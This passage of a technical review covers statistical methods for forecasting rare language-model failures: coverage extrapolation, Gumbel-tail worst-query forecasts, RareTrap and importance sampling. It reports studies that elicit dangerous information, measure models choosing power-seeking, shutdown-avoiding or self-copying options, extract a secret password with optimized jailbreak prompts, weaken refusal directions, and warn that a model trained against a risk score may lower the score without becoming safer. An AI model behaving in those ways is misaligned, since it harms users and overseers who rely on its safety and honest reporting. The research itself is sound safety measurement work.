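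The theorem applies to prompts drawn at random from a population. In a fixed benchmark, each problem is formally a separate experiment with its own p. Because different values of p give different chances of success, the data determine every p in principle, even with one sample per problem. The evaluator could learn each p by repeating the evaluation indefinitely, which amounts to drawing more samples per problem.

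Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts per problem can make the estimate for a benchmark's own problems as precise as one likes, but leave uncertainty about problems outside it. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed to solve two of 128 MATH problems in 10,000 attempts at each. For MATH problems in general, that result is consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 5.5%, and only testing more problems would narrow that range.

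The theorem also assumes that samples on the same prompt are independent. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analyze a weaker condition, in which all attempts in a session share a hidden success rate. In the extreme case, the attempts all succeed or all fail, so with a 10% success rate, ten attempts would give 10% coverage instead of 65%. They report that the dependence within a problem is close to zero for ordinary repeated sampling. Dependence is a more serious concern when attempts build on the same partial answer.

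Adaptive sampling also changes the calculation, because n varies across prompts. Extra samples on hard prompts let an evaluator measure coverage directly at larger k on those prompts. Singh and Singh argue that these samples still can't determine coverage at a much larger k without some assumption about the difficulty distribution.

Parametric forecasts can still be useful. The extreme distributions that set the ends of the range are often strange. With 16 samples, each contains just nine values of p, one of them exactly 0 or 1, and real benchmarks are unlikely to look like that. Both the exponentiated power law and the beta-binomial model have forecast coverage to within a few points on data held back from the fit. Singh and Singh accept such results as good evidence that a model predicts well, and object only to treating a fitted exponent as something learned from the counts. The practical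 disagreement is over how far accurate forecasts up to 10,000 attempts support forecasts at a million, which nobody has checked.

### What a forecast should report

For k up to n, Singh and Singh recommend measuring coverage directly, with at least k samples on every prompt, and keeping a full record of the prompt, length cap, answer parser and scorer. For larger k, they ask evaluators to report three things:

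1. The exact quantity they are forecasting and how they drew the samples.
2. The identified set, or a confidence region that allows for the limited number of prompts.
3. Each parametric forecast, labeled as depending on its model, with its accuracy on held-out data.

They want the same separation for tail exponents and constants. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, such a report would give a measured failure rate of 17.1% at 100 samples and, from the bound above, a range from practically zero to 17.1% at 10,000. It would then list the exponentiated power law's forecast of 2.7% as an estimate that depends on the chosen curve, next to the 1.6% that Brown and colleagues later measured.

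The second item is the hardest to supply. The narrow ranges in the reanalysis assume exact counts, and the bound that works with a realistic number of prompts is too wide to guide most decisions.

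## Forecasting the riskiest query at deployment scale

A developer planning a release often needs a forecast for more queries than the evaluation used, not for more samples per prompt. That forecast depends on the few queries most likely to trigger the behavior, and the evaluation probably doesn't include the riskiest of them.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes forecasting the riskiest query by fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest queries in the evaluation and extending the line to the number of queries expected at deployment. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on the company's Claude models.

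### The elicitation probability

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one sampled response to it shows an unwanted behavior. It is the same quantity as the single-attempt probability p, applied to that behavior.

If a model gives a safe response to each of 1,000 queries, the yes-or-no results contain nothing to extrapolate. Yet p may be one in a trillion on most of these queries and one in ten thousand on the riskiest. Jones and colleagues use such differences, so they can make a forecast before the model has failed even once. They forecast three quantities for a deployment with N queries:

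- **Worst-query risk** is the highest p among the N queries.
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance that at least one response shows the behavior when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

All three forecasts depend on Q(N), the value of p that only one query in N exceeds. Jones and colleagues use Q(N) as the forecast of worst-query risk. They estimate behavior frequency as 1/N, where N is the value at which Q(N) reaches the threshold. To forecast aggregate risk, they simulate N queries, taking p from the evaluation data for ordinary queries and from the forecast for rarer ones.

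### Extreme-value theory

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare extremes. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* compares its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, to the central limit theorem, which describes averages. Take the largest of many independent draws and rescale it suitably. If its distribution settles down at all as the number of draws grows, the limit must be one of three types:

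- **Gumbel**, when large values become rare roughly exponentially fast. Normal, lognormal and exponential distributions all lead to this type.
- **Fréchet**, when large values become rare only as a power law, so new records can far exceed old ones.
- **Weibull**, when the values have an upper limit that they approach in a regular way.

A single formula with a shape parameter covers all three types. *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) notes that estimating this parameter has the advantage of determining the type from the data. Jones and colleagues instead assume the Gumbel type and leave testing the alternatives to later work.

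They don't apply it to p directly, because a straight line in p would eventually pass 1. They first convert each p to an elicitation score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.63 for a p of one in a million, −2.22 for one in ten thousand, 0.37 for one half and 4.6 for 99%.

They expect a Gumbel type partly because so many distributions lead to it, and partly by analogy with training. A model's average loss, which is a negative log-probability, tends to fall as a power law in the computation used for training. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimization, so −log p for the riskiest query might fall as a power law in N. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't guarantee that real queries behave this way.

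### A line through the ten highest scores

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. For a Gumbel distribution with center μ and spread β,

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)).

When ψ is large, the inner exponential is tiny. Since 1 − e^(−x) is almost equal to x for small x, log S(ψ) is then close to −(ψ − μ)/β, which is a straight line in ψ. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Compute the scores of all m evaluation queries and sort them.
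2. Estimate the share of queries above the i-th highest score as i/(m + 1).
3. Fit the line log S = aψ + c to the ten highest scores by least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. Set S to 1/N, solve for ψ and convert the result back to a probability.

Jones and colleagues don't state the rule in step 2. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) inferred it from one of Jones and colleagues' charts.

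In step 4, log(1/N) = aψ + c gives

ψ = −(log N + c)/a.

Jones and colleagues print this as −(log N − c)/a, with the wrong sign on c, while Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct version. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the printed formula doesn't pass through the points used to fit the line.

Converting the score back to a probability gives

Q(N) = exp(−A N^(−b)), with A = e^(c/a) and b = −1/a.

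This is the exponentiated power law again, with the number of queries in place of the number of samples. It rises to 1 for any line that slopes downward, just as the coverage fits rise to 100%. The formula therefore predicts that, for large enough N, some query will trigger the behavior almost every time, whatever the evaluation found.

Suppose an evaluation of 1,000 queries finds that the top 1% starts at p = 10^−6 and the top 0.1% at p = 10^−4. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, as the queries become ten times as rare. If the line holds, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold step, to 2.67, 1.78 and so on. This gives b ≈ 0.176 and A ≈ 31.1. With these values, the correct formula gives 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000 queries, while the misprinted one gives 99.6%.

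The table compares this forecast with two other tails that pass through the same two points. In one, the scores follow a normal distribution. In the other, no query has a p above 1%, and each tenfold step halves the exponent's distance from 2.

| Queries | Straight line | Normal scores | Ceiling at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
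| 1 million | 6.5% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | 45% | 14% | 0.9% |

A normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel type, but its log S curves downward and is approximately straight only over short stretches. Schwarzer and Niekum make the same point about normal and lognormal tails. So even if the Gumbel assumption is right, a line fitted to a thousand queries can be far from the true curve at a billion.

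Behavior frequency is far more sensitive than worst-query risk to the shape of the tail. If the tail follows the straight line, about one query in 2.4 billion has a p above 0.5. With normal scores, about one in 10^15 does, and with the ceiling, none do. The first two tails differ by a factor of about three in worst-query risk at a billion queries, but by a factor of about 500,000 in behavior frequency.

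Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. In the straight-line example, the average p over all queries is about 1.3 in a million. A deployment with a million queries therefore has about a 74% chance of at least one bad response, although the riskiest query's p is only about 6.5%.

### Tests against held-out queries

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 requests for dangerous information. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers removed queries that contained the answer's keyword, to imitate a user who doesn't already know the answer.

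In most of these tests, p was the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence containing the answer. A single pass through the model gives this probability exactly, with no sampling. For behavior frequency, p was the probability of the keyword given the words before it, which is higher. The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation instead of only the top ten.

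The table gives the average absolute error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets. It also includes a later test in which models chose between two actions.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information, worst-query risk | 1.7 (47-fold) | 2.4 (235-fold) |
| Dangerous information, behavior frequency | 0.80 (6-fold) | 3.7 (4,500-fold) |
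| Dangerous information, aggregate risk | 1.3 (19-fold) | 2.5 (330-fold) |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 (1.1-fold) | 0.12 (1.3-fold) |
| Misaligned choices, behavior frequency | 1.05 (11-fold) | 4.1 (12,500-fold) |

The worst-query test used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Jones and colleagues pooled the results for all four, so they give no separate accuracy for the base models.

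The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but its average miss was 47-fold, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by far more. Even if every forecast in the 72% had missed by a full factor of ten, the rest would have to miss by about 2,500-fold on average. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports a higher figure, 86% within a factor of ten, for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

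Many of these misses would not matter in practice. A particular sentence is often so improbable that the chart of forecasts extends down to 10^−40, and confusing 10^−30 with 10^−32 would not change any decision. The average errors in the probabilities themselves were all below 0.02, but this is also a weak test, because any tiny forecast scores well when the true risk is close to zero.

Increasing the evaluation set from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the Gumbel-tail method's average worst-query error by 0.68 powers of ten, but the baseline's by only 0.08. With 100 evaluation queries and 10,000 at deployment, the baseline was slightly better, with an error of 2.10 against 2.15. The errors for the largest deployments are based on few cases, since 100,000 queries are enough for only one deployment set of 50,000 or more.

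The baseline forecasts behavior frequency poorly because most of its data are ordinary queries, which may contain little information about the extremes. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* gives human height as an example of the same problem. A normal distribution fits heights well within two or three standard deviations of the mean, but underestimates how extreme the tallest and shortest people are. The baseline's frequency errors even grew with more evaluation data, from 3.3 powers of ten at 100 queries to 4.0 at 1,000.

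Much of the Gumbel-tail method's error also comes from luck in the choice of evaluation queries. When Jones and colleagues averaged its frequency forecasts over many random evaluation sets, the error fell from a factor of about 6 to about 2.4. A developer usually can't do this, because it takes many more queries than one evaluation set contains.

Jones and colleagues tested aggregate risk on up to 500,000 queries, but they drew these repeatedly from the same pool of 100,000. The test therefore included no query rarer than those already in the pool. They note that this slightly understates the true risk.

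### Sampled responses and misaligned choices

A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for dangerous information because a model can give the same answer in many other words. So Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled full responses. They drew 100 responses per query, or 500 where successes were very rare, and counted a response as harmful if it contained the keyword anywhere, even if it was a refusal.

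With up to 1,000 evaluation queries and up to 10,000 at deployment, the method's forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, or about 1.5-fold. Using the highest p seen in the evaluation as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 powers of ten. When p stayed below 0.5 during evaluation but passed it at deployment, the method predicted a value above 0.5 three quarters of the time. That figure includes only deployments where p passed 0.5, so it doesn't measure how often the method raises false alarms.

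Sampling also adds noise that looks like a tail. If 1,000 queries all had a p of 1% and an evaluator drew 100 responses to each, the highest observed rate would usually be 5% or 6%. A line fitted to the top ten rates would then predict still higher rates at deployment, even though every p is 1%. The test can't detect this problem because the deployment values contain the same kind of noise from equally limited sampling.

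The test of misaligned choices used two-option questions rather than dangerous requests. An updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, the same model answered 107 questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Here p was the probability of choosing the misaligned option.

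Anthropic's summary highlights an average error in worst-query risk of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. These figures include questions where the highest p in the evaluation was already above 0.5, which left little to forecast. On questions where it was below 0.5, the error was 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the baseline, so the method's advantage shrank from a factor of about 2.5 to about 1.3. On random groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

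Jones and colleagues also tried using the forecasts to plan a search for dangerous queries. A tester with a fixed budget can buy many queries from a cheap model or fewer, better ones from an expensive model. Across 223 combinations of budget, price and evaluation size, choosing by forecast was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100.

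### How much ten scores can support

With 1,000 evaluation queries, the ten highest scores cover the range from one query in 100 to one in 1,000, a single factor of ten. Forecasting for a billion queries means extrapolating over six more factors of ten, while the tests went at most three beyond the evaluation. That is twice the distance on a logarithmic plot, although Jones and colleagues say that going further needs only slightly more extrapolation on such a plot.

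The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as roughly a one-in-1,000 event, but chance makes its true rarity uncertain. With 90% probability, it is between one in 330 and one in 19,500. If the top query in the worked example were really a one-in-20,000 event, redrawing the line through that point and the one-in-100 point would lower the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 0.03%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two reduces the effect of this chance variation but doesn't eliminate it.

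Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a slope estimated from ten scores has an error of around 1/√10, or 32%, at best. The table shows how an error of that size in either direction changes the worked example, holding the one-in-100 point fixed.

| Queries | Slope 32% too low | Original forecast | Slope 32% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.24% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| 1 million | 1.0% | 6.5% | 20% |
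| 1 billion | 14% | 45% | 72% |

Using more scores would make the slope more precise, but the extra scores would come from less extreme queries and may not lie on the same line. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. The usual mathematical guarantees, set out in *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (2021), require the number of tail points to grow without limit as the sample grows, while becoming an ever smaller share of it. The Gumbel-tail method always uses ten, so a larger evaluation moves the line closer to deployment scale but doesn't reduce the relative error in its slope.

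These results set no fixed distance at which a forecast stops being useful, and extrapolating is often better than relying on the observed maximum. *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2021) gives an example in which the observed quantiles are strongly biased once the sample is expected to contain fewer than one value beyond the target, while extreme-value extrapolation stays approximately unbiased. The guarantee holds only if the distribution's rescaled maxima converge to one of the three limiting types, and a finite sample can't confirm that for the part of the tail it never reached.

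Jones and colleagues found that their method usually forecasts too much risk. Its worst-query forecasts for dangerous information were too low only 34% of the time, which they compare with 50% for an unbiased method. The bias is probably larger than that comparison suggests, because even a perfect estimate of Q(N) would be too low about 63% of the time. By definition, each query has a 1-in-N chance of exceeding Q(N), so the worst of N queries exceeds it that often.

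Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of the bias to the rule i/(m + 1). On a logarithmic scale, the highest score is on average about 1.8 times rarer than the rule implies. The method therefore overestimates how fast scores climb with N, and the error grows with the length of the forecast. Jones and colleagues saw the error grow in the same way in their search experiment.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of Schwarzer and Niekum's work, notes that overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it. But the later version warns against treating this bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on the shape of the tail and the length of the forecast.

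### When deployment contains other kinds of queries

On real user prompts, the forecast was instead too low for all eleven models Schwarzer and Niekum tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word.

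In one example, they fitted the line to 50 of 250 evaluation prompts and forecast the highest p in a deployment set of 2,050 other prompts. The forecast was about 60 times too low, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the evaluation set. They chose this example because its error was large, the ninth-largest underestimate among 40 sets of prompts.

The difference probably comes from how varied the queries are. In the main tests by Jones and colleagues, one model wrote all the queries for a given request from the same instructions. Real prompts come from many people with many purposes, and a rare kind can be much riskier than the common ones. If the evaluation contains no prompts of that kind, the line describes only the other kinds.

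Schwarzer and Niekum built a controlled version of this problem. They gave a model a secret password, told it never to reveal the password, and sent it prompts that tried to extract it. About 0.32% of the prompts contained text optimized to break the model. At that rate, an evaluation of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

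They then fine-tuned the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. The squared forecast error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, and the risk also fell. But without safeguards against raising the risk, training made the forecast more accurate while increasing the highest leak probability from about 0.11 to over 0.5. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

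These forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test a change in the mix of queries, but note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their riskiest query, if N is large enough. For example, adding one very dangerous query per hundred million would hardly change the overall mix, but a deployment with billions of queries would include dozens of them.

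The reliance on fixed sentences is easier to remove. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues had a grading model judge whole responses and used direct estimators that need far fewer samples than plain repeated sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also suggests feeding direct estimates of p into the Gumbel-tail forecast.

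Angell and colleagues tested a forecast of this kind on 7,725 rewrites of 309 harmful requests. They used a random 30% of the rewrites to estimate how p is distributed, then predicted the chance that the worst query in an unseen set would exceed various thresholds. The predictions were close to the results on the other 70%. But this was only a 2.3-fold extrapolation, and the random split put rewrites of nearly every request in both parts. The experiment supports using judged responses in place of fixed sentences, but it hardly tests forecasts at deployment scale.

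### Behavioral tails in black-box models

Another way to study rare failures is to search for progressively worse cases while tracking how rare they are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RareTrap. It needs only a model's responses, not its weights or token probabilities, so it also works on commercial models.

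RareTrap needs a precisely defined source of prompts. It draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens, using the geometry of a small open model's vocabulary. The search for extreme responses then proceeds in levels:

1. Send 1,000 random prompts to the model and score how extreme each response is.
2. Keep the most extreme 10%.
3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, rejecting any change that takes the response back below the cutoff, until there are 1,000 again.
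4. Repeat until at least 10% of the responses pass the target, then multiply the shares from all the levels.

If 10% of the first set pass the first cutoff, 10% of the next set pass the second, and 30% of the set after that reach the target, multiplying these fractions gives an estimated probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%, without assuming a shape for the tail.

Eshra and colleagues applied RareTrap to responses of at least 20,000 tokens and to extreme repetition. They ran it five times in each of four configurations, and in all four the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about its accuracy for probabilities much smaller than those they tested.

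With prompts from the same source, the estimated probability of a 20,000-token response across ten open models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. It was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and about 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both set to reason at length. The Claude estimate used 3,700 prompts, and direct sampling with that many would have found only about one such response.

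The estimates depended as much on the source of the prompts as on the model being tested. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by about a factor of 50. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the probability of an overlong response was 54.5% with prompts based on its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts based on another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that the estimates don't measure how often the behavior would occur in deployment.

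The intermediate cutoffs also suggest how well an extrapolation would have worked. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest 10% of responses started at 878 tokens, the longest 1% at 1,719 and the longest 0.1% at 8,118. From the first two figures alone, length seems to double with each tenfold step in rarity. A forecast based on that pattern would put the chance of reaching 20,000 tokens at about 2 in a million, roughly 150 times lower than RareTrap's estimate. It would have missed the sharp rise in length because that rise starts only among the rarest 1% of prompts.

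## Measuring a rare probability instead of extrapolating to it

An evaluator who can estimate each prompt's p directly doesn't need to assume a shape for the left tail. With accurate values of p, however small, the evaluator can compute the whole coverage curve and test one that has already been fitted. The power law fitted earlier to CodeContests predicts that about 11 of the 140 problems will get their first solution between 10,000 and 100,000 samples. Checking this by plain sampling would take almost 8 million more samples on the 87 unsolved problems. Estimating p on those problems could take far fewer samples, but only with a way to make correct solutions appear more often.

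### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a second model, called the proposal, that shows the behavior more often than the target model does. It then corrects for the difference. Let P(x) be the probability that the target writes response x, and Q(x) the probability that the proposal does. The estimate of p is the average, over n responses from the proposal, of

h(x) · P(x) / Q(x),

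where h(x) is 1 if the response shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the response's weight. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every response with the behavior that the target can produce.

Suppose the target shows a behavior once in 100,000 samples, always through one of two responses, A and B. The table compares two proposals that each show the behavior half the time.

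| Response | Target | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 in a million | 20% | 0.00002 | 49.99% | 0.000008 |
| B | 6 in a million | 30% | 0.00002 | 0.01% | 0.06 |

With the balanced proposal, 1,000 draws contain about 500 responses with the behavior. The estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, with a typical error of about 3%.

With the lopsided proposal, 1,000 draws have a 90% chance of containing no B. The estimate is then about 4 in a million, which is 60% too low. This error isn't visible in the sample, because every response with the behavior is an A with the same small weight. If B appears once, the estimate jumps to about 64 in a million, more than six times the true value. The estimates average to the true value over many runs, even though almost every individual run misses it.

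The squared relative error averages (M − 1)/n, where M is the sum of P(x)²/Q(x) over all responses with the behavior, divided by p². M is 2 for the balanced proposal, about 3,600 for the lopsided one and 100,000 for plain sampling. Reducing the typical error to 10% therefore takes about 100, 360,000 or 10 million draws, respectively. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate M from the same draws, which may not include the responses that make M large.

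Long responses make this worse, because a response's weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the target and the proposal differ by only 5% on each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000.

Even a poor proposal can give a useful lower bound on p. The estimate is never negative and its average is at most p, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times p. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a lower bound on p at 95% confidence. Suppose a prompt produces no success in 10,000 plain samples, which sets no lower limit on p, and importance sampling gives an estimate of 2 in a million. Then, at 95% confidence, p is at least 1 in 10 million, so about 7 million samples are enough for an even chance of seeing the behavior.

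### Rare tokens in small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested several estimators on problems where they could find the answer by brute force.

The experiments used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, at temperature 0, so each input had one fixed output. Only the inputs were random. They were strings of random tokens of eight kinds, such as English words, Python code and hexadecimal characters. The goal was to estimate the share of inputs on which the model would choose a particular token next. This share corresponds to behavior frequency in deployment forecasts, with each query's p equal to either 0 or 1.

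For each model and kind of input, the experiment used 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The reference probabilities were estimated from 4.3 billion random inputs, but each estimator was allowed only 65,536 model calls, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under plain sampling. The reference values for the rarest tokens are rough, since a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

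Two of the estimators used importance sampling. One raised the probability of input tokens that tend to increase the target token's score, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk toward high-scoring inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could also use combinations of tokens. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

The other two estimators used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before choosing a token. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent. Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD in Wu and Hilton's comparison. The simpler activation method, which fits a normal distribution,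 was barely better than giving the same answer for every token.

That ranking depends on how the comparison treats estimates of zero. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate e of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/e − ln(p/e) − 1, which is infinite when e is zero. Since their methods often returned zero, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that nobody would have those true values in practice. It proposes a loss that stays finite at zero:

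loss = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to e.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, while α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss, which is 4.8 times as large for a tenfold underestimate as for a tenfold overestimate. With α = 1.5 and ε = 0, the loss is the same for both.

On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the importance-sampling estimates were often zero for the rarest tokens, because the search found no input that produced them. QLD's estimates were not zero, but they were usually too high. *Estimating Rare Events* adds GA-AMLS, which moves activations toward the target token in stages and multiplies the conditional probabilities, much as RareTrap does with prompts. Under the roughly symmetric loss, GA-AMLS beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied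 with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because its errors were mostly overestimates.

GA-AMLS still depends on an assumed tail. It draws its activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones, so the estimate can be wrong if real activations are distributed differently far from the center. In tuning, versions that assumed normal tails had a median loss about five times that of matching versions with heavier tails. Some severe underestimates on hexadecimal inputs also came from a mismatch in the tail. The method replaces an assumption about prompt difficulty with one about activations, which is easier to check near the center than in the tail, where it matters.

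### Harmful responses to a fixed request

Angell and colleagues estimate p separately for each harmful request, which is what calculating a coverage curve requires. They first drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The table compares the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response under repeated sampling with the share that did so when the model gave a single response, always picking its most likely token.

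| Model | Single response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

They built the proposal by weakening the direction associated with refusing in the same model's activations, which made harmful responses more common. Two adjustments kept the proposal close to the target. They could mix the two models' probabilities at each token, and they could let the original model finish the response after a set number of tokens. The weight stops changing once the original model takes over, which limits the problem with long responses. They chose the settings on 10% of the requests and then used one proposal for all of them.

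With 1,000 samples per request, Angell and colleagues got estimates that generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and say that 500 can be enough to estimate a p of around 1 in 10,000. For such a request, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, each tested on 20 ordinary questions, and it helped most where the behavior was rarest.

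However, this comparison left out requests with no harmful response in 10,000 plain samples. These were 82% of the requests for Olmo and 73% for Phi-4, and they are the ones where a direct estimate would be most useful. Leaving them out also distorts the comparison near the limit, because a request with a p of 1 in 100,000 is included only if it happens to produce a harmful response, and its measured rate is then at least 1 in 10,000.

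The estimates below that level are therefore mostly unchecked. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. Among 25 ordinary rewrites of the request, the highest estimate was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. Plain sampling confirmed that rewrites with high estimates quickly produce harmful responses, but it could not confirm the 5 in a trillion, which would be too low if the proposal missed some kinds of harmful response. Wording clearly matters a great deal, but the factor of 300 million may be partly due to error in the smaller estimate.

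### Fifty million responses per prompt

Plain sampling can reach much rarer behaviors if the model is small enough. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters. They picked the prompts at random from short English messages in WildChat, sampled at temperature 1 without top-p truncation, and stopped each response at 50 tokens.

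They checked every response for seven behaviors that a simple text rule can detect, which gives 140 pairs of a prompt and a behavior. In 108 of these pairs, the behavior appeared at least 500 times, or at least once per 100,000 responses. The table gives frequencies per 100,000 responses for those 108 pairs.

| Behavior | Prompts with at least 500 cases | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
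| Em dash | 20 | 358 | 2,470 | 7,870 |
| Chinese character | 20 | 350 | 878 | 10,200 |
| Phrases like "it's not X, it's Y" | 19 | 1.5 | 38 | 631 |
| Same word three times in a row | 20 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 78 |
| Mention of ChatGPT | 12 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 369 |
| Profanity | 9 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 24 |
| Mention of goblins | 8 | 2.4 | 11 | 79 |

These data could test extrapolations far beyond 10,000 samples. An evaluator could fit a curve to the first 100 or 10,000 responses per prompt, forecast coverage at a million samples and compare the forecast with the standard estimate from all 50 million. For one behavior on these 20 prompts, that estimate has a standard error of at most about 1.4 percentage points. Em dashes and Chinese characters would be of little use because their coverage is practically complete by 10,000 samples. ChatGPT, profanity and goblins are better choices because each is rarer than 1 in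 100,000 on at least eight prompts.

Xun and colleagues report how many of the 140 pairs fall into each frequency range. They did not fit coverage curves, but these counts are enough for a rough test that treats all the pairs as one set.

| Single-attempt probability below | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 118 | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 70 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 32 | 23% |

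From the first row to the third, the share falls by a factor of about 1.3 with each tenfold step, as in a power-law tail with b of about 0.12. An evaluator who could measure no further than 1 in 10,000 might expect the next share to be 38%, or 53 pairs, but the measured number is 32 pairs. Extrapolating the power law to a million samples would leave 27% of the pairs without a case, while the true figure is at most 23%. In this example, the extrapolation is too pessimistic about coverage, and the tail changes shape just below the level that 10,000 samples can reach.

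The example mixes seven behaviors with very different frequencies, and its 140 pairs share only 20 prompts, so it is weak evidence of how often power laws fail. Fitting a separate curve to each behavior would be a fairer test, but each curve would be based on only 20 prompts. The behaviors are also text patterns in short replies from one small model, so even a good result might not carry over to solving mathematics problems or complying with dangerous requests.

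The benchmark compared ways of building proposals, and the results were poor. Across 21 of the pairs, Xun and colleagues used 960 draws from each proposal to estimate p by importance sampling. Estimates from proposals that used prompts written by another model were typically off by a factor of 20 to 90. The best single method without further adjustment, which trained the model on real examples of the behavior, was off by a factor of about four after some 4 million model calls. Plain sampling would do better with the same number of calls, because even when p is 1 in 100,000, 4 million draws contain about 40 cases, which gives a typical error of 16%.

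Proposals whose responses closely resembled the target's own had a median error of only 7%, but the others mostly gave estimates that were too low, as in the lopsided example. Steering the activations, the approach that worked for Angell and colleagues, never produced enough cases on 9 of the 21 pairs. It failed on every prompt for mentions of ChatGPT and goblins but on none for em dashes or profanity, so success on refusals doesn't mean the method will work for other behaviors.

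### Replaying real conversations

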